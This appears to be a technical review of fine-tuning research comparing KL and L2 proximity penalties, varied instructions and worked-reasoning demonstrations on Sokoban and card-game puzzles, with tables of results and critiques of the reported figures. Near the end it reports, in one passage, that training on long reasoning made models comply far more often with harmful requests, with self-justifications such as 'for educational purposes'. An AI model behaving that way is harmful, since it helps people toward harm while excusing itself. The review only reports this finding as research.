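| Harder variants | 10×10 grid, two boxes, or both | At least one card from 14 to 19, or five cards |
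| "Fake" | Prompt renames the moves, but scoring accepts only the old names | Prompt changes the values, but scoring uses the old ones |

The mixed variants change the instruction and add numbers above 10, which the training hands never contain. A high score on the fake test means the model is ignoring its prompt.

The appendix is ambiguous about the training puzzles. Lin and colleagues write that they trained on the standard configurations, but their description of the Sokoban training data mentions grids of up to 10×10 with one or two boxes. That description probably covers the test puzzles too. If the training set had included large grids, the harder variants would not test whether skill carries over from small puzzles to large ones.

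### How the penalties worked

All the training examples in this experiment used the same prompt and gave answers without reasoning. The researchers added one of two penalties to the SFT loss, either the reverse KL on the training prompts or the L2 anchor, multiplied by λ.

Lin and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 for each penalty, plus an L2 weight of 0.01 on General Points. They trained for five epochs, or passes through the data, compared with 15 in their main experiments.

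The two penalties can differ in strength at the same λ. In a model with eight billion weights, moving every weight by 0.0001 makes the sum of squared changes 80. At λ = 0.05 this adds 4 to the loss, as much as the SFT loss on a response that the model gives a probability of about 0.02. A fair comparison therefore has to use runs with similar accuracy on the trained task, not runs with the same λ.

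Before fine-tuning, the models rarely earned a reward on these puzzles. Both penalties therefore pull the fine-tuned model toward one that is bad at the puzzles but has not yet learned to ignore part of its prompt.

The formula that Lin and colleagues print for the KL term is incomplete. At each position t it contains only

π(yₜ | …) · log [π(yₜ | …) / π_base(yₜ | …)]

where yₜ is the demonstrated token. A KL divergence would add the same expression for every other token in the vocabulary. Without those terms, the quantity does not measure distance. If the base model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.90, the expression is lowest when the tuned model gives it about 0.33, and its value there is negative.

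This may be only an error in the write-up. The instructions Lin and colleagues published with their code don't settle the question, because they cover only ordinary SFT and RL runs, not runs with a penalty. Even if the training code followed the printed formula, the effect on accuracy would have been small. If the base model gives a decisive token a probability of 0.01, training at λ = 0.5 would raise it to 0.42 with the printed formula and 0.45 with the full reverse KL. At λ = 0.1, both would allow more than 0.99. The formulas differ more in how they treat the remaining probability, which the printed version lets the model spread over other tokens in any way.

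### Results on Sokoban

The scores for renamed moves are for letters, numbers and mixed symbols, in that order. The scores for harder puzzles are for a larger grid, two boxes, and both together, in that order.

| Model and penalty | Training kind | Renamed moves | Fake | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.92 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.83 | 0.38 / 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Llama, KL 0.05 | 0.97 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.26 / 0.08 |
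| Llama, KL 0.1 | 0.91 | 0 / 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.33 / 0.09 |
| Llama, KL 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.09 / 0.44 / 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.06 |
| Llama, L2 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.24 / 0.07 |
| Llama, L2 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.37 / 0.51 / 0.44 | 0 | 0.38 / 0.16 / 0.04 |
| Llama, L2 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.48 / 0.62 / 0.67 | 0 | 0.30 / 0.29 / 0.03 |
| Qwen, none | 0.99 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.41 / 0.18 |
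| Qwen, KL 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.01 / 0 / 0 | 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.37 / 0.15 |
| Qwen, L2 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.17 / 0.67 / 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.53 / 0.31 / 0.07 |
| Qwen, L2 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.22 / 0.50 / 0.11 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.36 / 0.09 |
| Qwen, L2 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.36 / 0.48 / 0.23 | 0 | 0.41 / 0.23 / 0.03 |

The table above omits two published rows for Qwen, with KL weights of 0.05 and 0.1. All 16 scores in those rows are identical to Llama's at the same weights, which is almost certainly a copying error. The scores look more like Llama's. With them, Llama's fake score is 0.83, 0.90, 0.33 and 0.13 as the KL weight rises, whereas Qwen's would be 0.98, 0.90, 0.33 and 0.88. However, they could be Qwen's scores copied into Llama's rows.

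Without a penalty, neither model solved any puzzle with renamed moves. A KL weight of 0.5 changed this for Llama, which scored 0.77 with mixed symbols, almost the same as its 0.78 with the original names, but only 0.09 with the letters A to D. It is odd that letters were so much harder than an arbitrary mixture. When Llama was trained on worked reasoning instead, mixed symbols gave the lowest of the three scores. The rise in all three scores is more informative than the size of any one of them.

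The same KL weight did not help Qwen with renamed moves. It also reduced accuracy only slightly, so a larger weight might have had an effect, but the researchers tested none above 0.5. The evidence that a KL penalty helps with renamed moves in Sokoban therefore comes from one model at one weight, where the penalty also lowered in-distribution accuracy by 14 percentage points.

The L2 anchor helped both models. In Qwen, the lightest anchor raised the score with numbered moves from 0 to 0.67 and left in-distribution accuracy at 0.99. This is the best result for any penalty in the experiment, although the scores with letters and mixed symbols reached only 0.17 and 0.12. Llama needed a heavier anchor and lost 11 to 15 points of in-distribution accuracy.

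The L2 anchor's advantage over KL doesn't come only from being a stronger penalty. At similar in-distribution accuracy, Llama averaged 0.43 on renamed moves with KL at 0.5, and 0.44 and 0.59 with the two heavier L2 anchors. Qwen averaged 0.28 with L2 at 0.1 and almost zero with KL at 0.5, even though the L2 run was slightly more accurate in distribution.

This result is surprising because, in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, distance between weights predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. A possible reason is that the KL penalty compared the two models only on training prompts, which all named the moves up, down, left and right, so it didn't directly limit what the model did when the moves were named 1 to 4. The L2 anchor limits changes to the weights, which the model uses for every prompt. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a KL penalty that included some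 renamed prompts might do as well as the anchor.

With a KL weight of 0.1, Llama's fake score fell from 0.83 to 0.33, but its scores on renamed moves stayed between 0 and 0.06. The model had often stopped succeeding with the old names without learning to succeed with the new ones, so a low fake score doesn't show that a model is following the new instruction.

### Results on General Points

The columns headed "5 / 7" give success rates when the prompt says that face cards are worth 5 or 7.

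| Penalty | Llama: training kind | Llama: 5 / 7 | Llama: fake | Qwen: training kind | Qwen: 5 / 7 | Qwen: fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0 / 0 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.01 |
| KL 0.05 | 0.66 | 0 / 0 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.10 |
| KL 0.1 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.03 |
| KL 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.03 |
| L2 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.17 / 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0 |
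| L2 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0 |
| L2 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0 |
| L2 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.09 | 0 |

With a KL weight of 0.5, Llama's in-distribution accuracy fell much further here than on Sokoban, from 0.71 to 0.10 compared with 0.92 to 0.78 there. At weights of 0.05 and 0.1, accuracy stayed above 0.64, but Llama still solved none of the hands with new card values. Any useful compromise would have to lie between 0.1 and 0.5, a range the experiments didn't cover.

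The sudden fall is expected from the reverse-KL formula for a single decisive token, which also suggests why the penalty does less harm in Sokoban. A Sokoban move is one of four options. If the base model gives the right one a probability of 0.25, training can still raise it to 0.80 with a penalty weight of 0.5. A General Points formula contains several numbers and operators, and the base model may give the right one a very low probability at some positions. At 0.01, the same weight allows training to raise it only to 0.45. Mistakes also matter more in General Points because one wrong number ruins a formula, while a Sokoban player can often walk back after a wrong move.

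The lightest L2 anchor gave Llama its best tradeoff. Accuracy with the original card values fell by 15 points, while scores with the new values rose from zero to 0.17 and 0.25. Heavier anchors greatly lowered accuracy on the training task and raised neither score by more than a point.

Qwen had much less to gain from a penalty, because it was already responding to the card values in its prompt. Without one, its fake score was 0.01 and it solved about a quarter of the hands with new values. With a penalty, 12 of its 14 scores on those hands were lower and the other two were 0.02 higher. A penalty clearly helped with changed instructions only where ordinary SFT had produced a model that ignored them, which happened with Llama on both tasks and Qwen on Sokoban.

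The General Points baselines may have trained for longer than the penalised models. All 16 baseline scores across the two models, including those on mixed and harder hands, are identical to scores in the paper's main experiments, which trained for up to 15 epochs and reported the best checkpoint (saved version of the model). Unless the best checkpoints came within the first five epochs, the baselines had more training. This would not explain Llama's collapse, because its accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.10 between the lightest and heaviest KL penalties, but it could explain the smaller differences from the baseline.

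### Did penalties make harder puzzles worse?

Lin and colleagues conclude that penalties help with changed instructions, limit or reduce in-distribution accuracy, and lower performance on the harder variants. Their tables give little support to the last claim.

Each penalised model has three scores on harder Sokoban puzzles. All 12 of Qwen's were lower than without a penalty. For Llama, 11 of 18 were higher, six were lower and one was unchanged. With a KL weight of 0.1, Llama's success rate rose from 0.38 to 0.54 on the larger grid and from 0.17 to 0.33 with two boxes. A light L2 anchor also raised all three scores, which matters because the copying error did not affect that row.

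But these gains don't establish that a light penalty helps on harder puzzles. In the main experiments, Llama without a penalty scored 0.53 on the larger grid, 0.30 with two boxes and 0.08 with both. These scores almost match those with the KL weight of 0.1, so longer training and the choice of checkpoint made as much difference as the penalty. The researchers chose checkpoints for the main experiments by their average score on the tests themselves, excluding the fake one, and this method favours high scores. Chance could also contribute, because if each score came from 100 puzzles, two models with the same true success rate of 0.45 would typically differ by about 0.07.

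Qwen's clearest decline was on large grids with two boxes. Without a penalty, it solved 18% of these puzzles in the penalty experiment and 19% in the main one. With L2 anchors of increasing weight, it solved 7%, 9% and 3%. The two lighter anchors barely changed its in-distribution accuracy, so a loss of skill on small puzzles can't explain the decline. The evidence is weaker for small grids with two boxes, where Qwen solved 31% and 36% with the two lighter anchors, compared with 41% and 35% in the two experiments without a penalty.

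General Points can't show a decline because, without a penalty, both models solved at most 2% of the hands with large numbers or five cards. No penalty setting gave a score above 5% on these hands. The L2 anchor slightly raised scores on the mixed variants, where the model has to use numbers above 10. When all face cards were worth 12, Llama went from 0 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and Qwen from 0.07 to about 0.11. These gains are small, but they run opposite to the researchers' summary.

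The tables therefore support the narrower claim that an L2 anchor made Qwen worse at the hardest Sokoban puzzles, including at weights that left its performance on small puzzles intact.

### Do harder puzzles need a larger move?

Lin and colleagues explain the decline by saying that the harder variants "require a larger policy update and stronger algorithmic scaffolding" than a penalty allows. "Scaffolding" here means worked reasoning in the training examples. A model may be able to learn small puzzles while staying fairly close to its base, but handling two boxes on a large grid may require a larger update than the penalty permits.

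Qwen's results with a light L2 anchor fit this account, but Llama's with a light KL penalty or L2 anchor do not. The account also has a more basic problem. According to the researchers' main description, the training set contains no harder puzzles, so removing the penalty only lets the model move further toward the moves demonstrated on small grids. However far a model must move to solve large puzzles, training on small ones won't necessarily move it there.

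One could also test the claim about distance by training two copies of a model without a penalty, one on small grids and the other on large grids, until each had the same success rate on its own kind of puzzle, and then comparing their distances from the base model. Lin and colleagues report no such comparison.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a closely related idea. They use a standard result from learning theory which says that, with high probability, the average test loss is at most

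training loss + C × √[(D + small terms) / (2n − 1)] + C × (mismatch between test and training data)

Here n is the number of training examples, C is the largest possible loss, and D is a KL divergence that measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model's weights. The theory treats the weights before and after training as random, so D compares probability distributions over weights, not over responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that fitting harder training data may require a larger D, but state that the bound does not imply this.

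In the Sokoban experiment, the difficulty changes only in the test data. Harder test puzzles increase the mismatch term, which the penalty does not affect. The penalty lowers the middle term and raises the training loss. So the bound gives no particular reason for a model to move further from its base model to do well on harder test puzzles. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the true loss may behave differently.

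Liu and colleagues also showed that moving away from the base can damage performance on harder problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on computer-generated word problems requiring two to eight arithmetic operations. They then fine-tuned copies on problems of a single difficulty, without a proximity penalty, and tested each copy on problems requiring two to 20 operations. Copies trained on relatively easy problems improved on easy tests but got worse on harder ones. Staying closer to the starting model might have preserved some of their skill on harder problems.

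The same paper contains some evidence that restraint makes hard material difficult to learn. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's gradient by the probability the model already gives that token, so the model learns less from tokens it finds unlikely. Like a proximity penalty, this discourages large changes. Liu and colleagues found that DFT could beat SFT when the training problems were very hard and examples were few. With enough examples, SFT overtook it, which they attribute to DFT's limited capacity to fit complex data. They trained models on hard problems, whereas Lin and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles and tested them on hard ones.

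Models often fail to transfer skill from easy problems to hard ones, even without a penalty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that this transfer is limited and weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. Without a penalty, Qwen's success rate fell from 0.99 on small puzzles to 0.56 on large grids and 0.18 on large grids with two boxes. Even the heaviest L2 anchor lowered the rate by only another 0.15 in each case, so the harder puzzles accounted for most of the drop.

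### The starting model's ability

Whether a penalty helps or harms may depend more on what the base model can already do than on how hard the test is. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a small transformer that had to find paths through a network of 100 points. They used SFT to train it on examples of valid paths, then continued with RL, with and without a KL penalty, and tested it on pairs of start and end points it had never seen.

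Without the penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but it eventually gave only one path for each pair. As its paths became less varied, further training lowered its accuracy on new pairs. With the penalty, it kept giving a variety of correct paths and overfitted less, but it was less accurate on the training pairs and improved only to a limited extent on new ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty can improve generalisation when the base model is already capable, but can hinder learning when the base model is weak, because the penalty stops useful steps with a very low starting probability from becoming common enough.

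Their new pairs were not harder than the training pairs, and they used RL, so the result doesn't apply directly to the Sokoban experiment. It does suggest that a penalty works less well when it keeps the model close to one that can rarely solve the puzzle. A penalty toward a model that already plays moderately well might give better results on harder puzzles than Lin and colleagues obtained.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) gives another example of a penalty whose effect depended on the starting model. The study fine-tuned networks that had been through the same kind of pretraining from different random seeds. Under ordinary fine-tuning, networks whose weights changed more tended to generalise worse (correlation −0.40). The researchers then penalised changes in the fifth layer's internal representations in four of the networks, whose generalisation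 scores had ranged from 0.10 to 0.23. Two improved to between 0.30 and 0.40, while the other two stayed near chance. Forgetting fell in only one network, whose error on a pretraining task dropped from 435 to 183 units.

Training length may also matter. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that when models train on long worked reasoning, their performance on other kinds of problem first falls, then recovers and eventually exceeds the base model's. Checkpoints from short runs can therefore make SFT look worse than it is. Lin and colleagues used answers without reasoning in the penalty experiment, so their models may not follow the same pattern. Five epochs may still have been too few, however. Without a penalty, Llama scored 15 points higher on the larger grid in the main experiments than in the five-epoch run.

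The tables also leave out unpenalised models that stopped early or trained with a smaller learning rate. Llama with a KL weight of 0.5 solved 78% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and learned to use some of the new move names. An ordinary SFT run stopped at 78% might have learned to use some of them too. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of learning the task less completely.

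## Changing the demonstrations: varied instructions and worked reasoning

Lin and colleagues argue that the model fails when the instruction changes because every training prompt contains the same instruction, so the model learns to ignore it. They tried two changes to the training examples, without a penalty. One varies the instruction from example to example, and the other demonstrates the reasoning behind each answer.

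### Why a fixed instruction stops mattering

Suppose every training prompt for a Sokoban model calls the upward move "up". Once the model has selected that move, it can read the name from the prompt or produce it from memory. Both strategies give the same output on every training example, so they have the same SFT loss and the same KL penalty on the training prompts.

Now suppose the four moves have new names in every example. A model that knows the right direction but ignores the definitions can at best spread its probability evenly over the four names in the prompt, which gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39 nats. The loss is almost zero for a model that looks the name up, so training now favours looking it up.

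Lin and colleagues tested their explanation with a "fake" version of Sokoban, in which only the old names earn points, so a model that follows its prompt scores zero. After SFT on answers alone, Qwen scored 0.93 and Llama 0.90, almost as high as on ordinary puzzles. When the scoring matched the prompt, both scored zero. The models were still choosing good moves but writing them with the old names.

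The models could use new names before training. Lin and colleagues measured how often answers used a permitted name, whether or not the move was good. This proportion started high and fell rapidly during training. Success on puzzles with renamed moves typically rose for a short time and then collapsed, so for a brief period the models had learned something about the puzzle and still used the new names.

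Qwen on General Points is the exception. After training with a single instruction, it still responded to the card values in its prompt, so a fixed instruction allows the failure but doesn't guarantee it. This fits the argument about the loss, but it doesn't explain why Qwen and Llama learned different strategies.

### Rewording an instruction is a different test

Some evidence appears to contradict the fixed-instruction account. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned assistants to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction per run. Choi then tested each model with ten paraphrases of the instruction and measured how much its ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, varied between them. Training on one instruction reduced this variation in the smaller models. The standard deviation fell from 0.091 to about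 0.03 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.033 to about 0.015 in the 4B model. In the 8B model, one training instruction lowered the deviation and another raised it. Neither change was statistically reliable, though the difference between them was.

The results don't contradict each other, because Choi's test can't distinguish a model that reads instructions better from one that ignores them. The ten versions of the instruction were paraphrases, and the two labels, "Relevant" and "Irrelevant", never changed. A model that ignored the instruction would therefore give the same answers under all ten versions and look perfectly robust. Renaming the moves does distinguish the two, because it changes the correct output.

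Other studies found that rewording the prompt alone lowers performance. *PAFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning with fixed prompts severely lowers performance on unseen ones, and that drawing each prompt at random from a prepared set prevents this without lowering task performance. The problem occurs in RL as well as SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), a Llama 7B agent trained by RL on one prompt format completed 90% of household tasks in a text game with that format, but only 72% to 79% with three others.

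### How Lin and colleagues built the new data

For Sokoban, they replaced up, down, left and right in each training example with four different words from a list of random words, and the prompt listed which word stood for which move. They kept the same 3,981 puzzle positions, from small grids with one box. For General Points, they varied the value of the face cards. In some examples all face cards counted as 8, or all as 9, and in others the jack counted as 7, the queen as 8 and the king as 9.

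To produce the written reasoning, Lin and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each puzzle with RL, then sampled 16 responses to every training prompt and kept the correct ones with their reasoning. These chain-of-thought demonstrations give the student model a procedure to imitate as well as an answer. They also let it do more computation before answering, because each token of reasoning adds another pass through its layers. A model that must name a move immediately has to plan the whole route in one pass.

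### Results on Sokoban

The scores are in the same order as in the penalty experiments. The renamed moves come first, with letters, numbers and mixed symbols, followed by the harder puzzles, with a larger grid, two boxes, and both together.

| Model and training | Training kind | Renamed moves | Fake | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 0.98 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.93 | 0.64 / 0.35 / 0.19 |
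| Qwen, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.89 / 0.84 | 0 | 0.53 / 0.33 / 0.09 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.80 / 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.57 / 0.28 |
| Qwen, both | 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0 | 0.74 / 0.58 / 0.40 |
| Qwen, RL | 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.69 / 0.55 | 0 | 0.34 / 0.36 / 0.10 |
| Llama, answers only | 0.92 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.53 / 0.30 / 0.08 |
| Llama, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.85 | 0 | 0.47 / 0.18 / 0.12 |
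| Llama, reasoning | 0.99 | 0.32 / 0.43 / 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.58 / 0.24 |
| Llama, both | 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.99 | 0 | 0.67 / 0.58 / 0.30 |
| Llama, RL | 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.28 / 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 / 0.05 / 0.02 |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves in both models. Reasoning alone solved it only partly, and Llama still succeeded on 32% of the fake puzzles. Making both changes raised Qwen's scores on renamed moves from zero to at least 0.97 and its score on the hardest puzzles from 0.19 to 0.40.

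Varied prompts without reasoning lowered some scores for both models. Qwen's in-distribution accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.91 and its score on the hardest puzzles from 0.19 to 0.09. Llama's in-distribution accuracy barely changed, but its score with two boxes fell from 0.30 to 0.18. These runs had no penalty limiting the update, yet Qwen lost about as much on the hardest puzzles as it did with a light L2 anchor. This weakens Lin and colleagues' explanation that penalised models did worse on harder puzzles because the penalty prevented a large enough update.

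Part of the in-distribution loss may come from the test. If random words replaced the original names in every training example, the model rarely or never saw "up" as the name of a move, so the puzzles meant to be in-distribution were effectively another renamed version. Qwen scored 0.91 on them, within its range of 0.84 to 0.92 on the other versions.

The renaming tests also allow a shortcut. In the examples Lin and colleagues give, the training prompts define the moves in the order up, down, left, right, and all three test versions keep that order. To move up, a model could copy the first word in the list without using its definition. A prompt that defined 1 as down and 2 as up would test whether the model relies on this shortcut.

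The tests also don't show that the model reads the rest of its prompt. The symbols for walls, boxes and targets stayed the same throughout training, so if the fixed-instruction account is right, a model could still ignore a prompt that redefined them. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) gives some reason for caution. It compared several ways of training models to be robust to the wording of a prompt and found that, even with the best method, the gap between the best and worst prompt remained as large as 40–57% of performance.

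### General Points and the RL baseline

Each cell gives the success rate for Qwen and then for Llama.

| Training | Training kind | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 12 | A card from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.23 / 0 | 0.07 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0 / 0.01 |
| Varied prompts | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0 |
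| Reasoning | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.26 / 0.18 |
| Both | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.23 |
| RL | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.22 / 0.37 |

In the card game, varied prompts raised in-distribution accuracy, probably because changing the card values also changes the sums and so gave the model a wider range of arithmetic to practise, whereas renaming the moves in Sokoban doesn't help it learn to push boxes.

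Both models did well when face cards were worth 5, a value that never appeared in the varied training prompts. When face cards were worth 12, which is outside the training range, the same models failed about nine times in ten. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations removed most of that difference. Unlike in Sokoban, worked reasoning alone was also nearly enough for the models to handle the changed card values.

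The RL models started from a short run of SFT on the reasoning demonstrations, because without it they almost never earned a reward. They then trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. SFT with both changes to the data beat the RL models on every test in both puzzles except one. On the five-card hands, Llama solved 37% with RL and 23% with SFT.

This evidence against RL is weaker than it looks. In Sokoban, the reward was 1 for choosing the same move as the search program and at most 0.1 for any other. Many positions have several equally good moves, so this reward removed RL's main advantage, which is that any correct answer can earn full reward. The best SFT runs also depended on RL, since their demonstrations came from an RL-trained model. Lin and colleagues present their recipe as a way to avoid exploration and reward design, but training the model that generated the demonstrations required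 both.

### How fair is the comparison with penalties?

On Sokoban with renamed moves, Qwen and Llama both averaged 0.88 with varied prompts. With a penalty instead, the best averages were 0.36 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, and in-distribution accuracy was also lower. The two sets of runs differ in other ways too, so the choice of remedy may not explain the whole gap.

The longer training in the data experiments (up to 15 epochs, compared with 5) can't explain the gap on renamed moves, because the longer runs on answers alone still scored zero there. Longer training matters more for harder puzzles, as does choosing checkpoints by test score, which the data experiments also did.

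A more basic difference is that the varied prompts vary exactly what the test varies. Someone who replaces the names of the moves in training already knows that the names will change, while a penalty doesn't require that knowledge. If a penalty works, it should also help with changes that nobody foresaw, but the experiments don't test either remedy on such changes. A developer who can list the ways in which instructions will change should put them in the training data. The results are much less useful for deciding what to do when the changes are unknown.

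The reasoning demonstrations add still more information. They contain the working of a model that had already mastered the puzzle, with up to 16 demonstrations per prompt, while the penalised models had only a single answer. On harder puzzles, the comparison is therefore mainly between more and less informative data.

Lin and colleagues also did not combine the remedies. Using a penalty with varied prompts might bring no further benefit, or it might preserve abilities that the new data don't cover.

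Sadrieh and Štefánik compared changes to the data with added loss terms more closely, though the terms they tested were not proximity penalties. One method trains a model to represent differently worded versions of an instruction similarly, and another penalises inconsistent responses to them. Both often failed to beat a much simpler procedure that uses one wording of the instruction for all examples in a batch and changes the wording between batches. The added terms improved the quantities they penalised, but the improvement did not carry over to new prompts.

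### Worked reasoning and general instruction-following

Lin and colleagues didn't report IFEval scores, so their results don't show whether a model trained on better data could still follow an instruction such as writing a letter in lowercase. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports these scores. The researchers fine-tuned models that had only been pretrained, using about 20,000 examples for eight epochs. The main dataset contained mathematics problems that Qwen3-32B had solved with long reasoning. A second version kept only the step-by-step solutions that followed the reasoning. A third paired the same problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, and a fourth used long reasoning about Countdown, the number puzzle.

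| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 61.3 | 52.3 | 39.6 |

The three mathematics datasets pose the same problems, so the differences in their results come from the responses. Training on human-written solutions lowered IFEval scores by 11 to 17 points. Training on the assistant's solutions without the reasoning gave the highest score for every model. The style and quality of the answers therefore mattered more for general instruction-following than whether the examples showed reasoning.

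Training on worked reasoning about one narrow puzzle, Countdown, raised Qwen3-14B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 77.8% to 91.5%, but scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell in all three models. These models had not yet been trained as assistants, so the scores partly reflect what they gained from imitating one. A finished assistant would gain less from the same training and could lose more.

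These researchers found the same dip and recovery on IFEval and on open-ended requests. Qwen3-14B was below its starting level after one epoch on the long mathematics reasoning and above it after eight. Its responses first became very long, with repeated exploration of unproductive paths, and then grew shorter as the scores recovered. For the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a higher IFEval score (63.4) than one pass over 20,000 (59.8).

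Longer training does not always help. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made little or no progress on any benchmark, and a high learning rate held constant for 16 epochs eventually lowered even the 14B model's mathematics scores. Training on long reasoning also made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. After this training, 67% of Qwen3-14B's responses to such requests contained self-justification, such as "for educational purposes", compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6% before training.

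### Which demonstrations to keep

The selection of demonstrations should matter too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did less well, but RL had sampled eight per problem. SFT matched RL when given the same total number of solutions, about 138,000 including wrong ones. SFT on a mixture with 90% of the solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one did better than RL.

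They attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, which small datasets miss. Format probably matters too. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 45.7 after RL but 1.1 after SFT on one solution per problem from the larger model. Guessing would score about 10, so 1.1 suggests that the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses. That test alone accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two averages. Some of the apparent failure of reasoning to transfer may therefore be a failure to answer in the required format.

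Removing examples can help too. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, fine-tuned models that read images and text. Before the main training, they sampled eight responses to each example and called it hard if all eight were wrong. Hard examples made up 13.5% of the image-classification data but produced the largest gradients. Removing the hard examples from the training data for two tasks raised the 7B model's average on four tests with unfamiliar images or descriptions from 57.6 to 61.1, compared with 59.5 for RL. (The paper prints 62.1, but the four scores average 61.1.) In-distribution accuracy on image classification fell by 2.3 points, and by 5.1 in a model from another family.

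This filter has much the same effect as a proximity penalty. It removes the examples to which the model gives the lowest probability, which would pull it furthest from where it started. It also has the same weakness, since it discards what the model most needs to learn. On Lin and colleagues' puzzles, which the base models could rarely solve, it would have removed nearly every example.

For harder problems, variety in the reasoning itself seems to help. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, described each correct solution by its sequence of steps, such as checking, backtracking or splitting into cases. From the same pool of solutions, they fine-tuned one model on a set that differed widely and another on a set that resembled one another, then gave both models the same RL. In one comparison, SFT used puzzles of difficulty 1 to 5, RL went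 up to 10, and the tests went up to 15. Qwen3-4B did better with diverse solutions at all 15 levels, by 1.5 to 7.4 points of accuracy. Diverse solutions also gave better results on Sokoban.

Zhang and colleagues measured these gains after RL, so the results don't establish that diverse reasoning would help as much after SFT alone. They also trained each model only once. The gains didn't extend to general instruction-following. With one public collection of solutions, the diverse selection tied with the similar one on IFEval and scored 0.6 points lower on IFBench, another test of following explicit instructions. With a second collection, it scored 1.0 point lower on IFBench.

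## Penalties and general abilities in other studies

The puzzle experiments didn't test whether a penalty protects abilities unrelated to the trained task. Other studies did, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.5 did almost nothing to preserve instruction-following. In another, a weight of 0.01 prevented more than 90% of the forgetting.

### Long mathematical reasoning

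Zhu and colleagues reported the failure when they tested a KL penalty against their own method, Proximal SFT, which clips the updates. They trained all the weights of two assistants, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for about ten epochs on mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. One variant of Proximal SFT started clipping only after a warm-up phase of ordinary SFT. The researchers chose checkpoints by their mathematics scores, which the table gives as an average over six tests. The IFEval scores use the looser check.

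| Training | Qwen: maths / IFEval | Llama: maths / IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 / 73.9 | 20.1 / 78.1 |
| SFT | 48.0 / 54.4 | 36.8 / 33.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 47.1 / 55.4 | 34.5 / 34.2 |
| Proximal SFT after warm-up | 48.2 / 55.1 | 38.4 / 33.1 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 / 73.0 | 35.9 / 69.8 |

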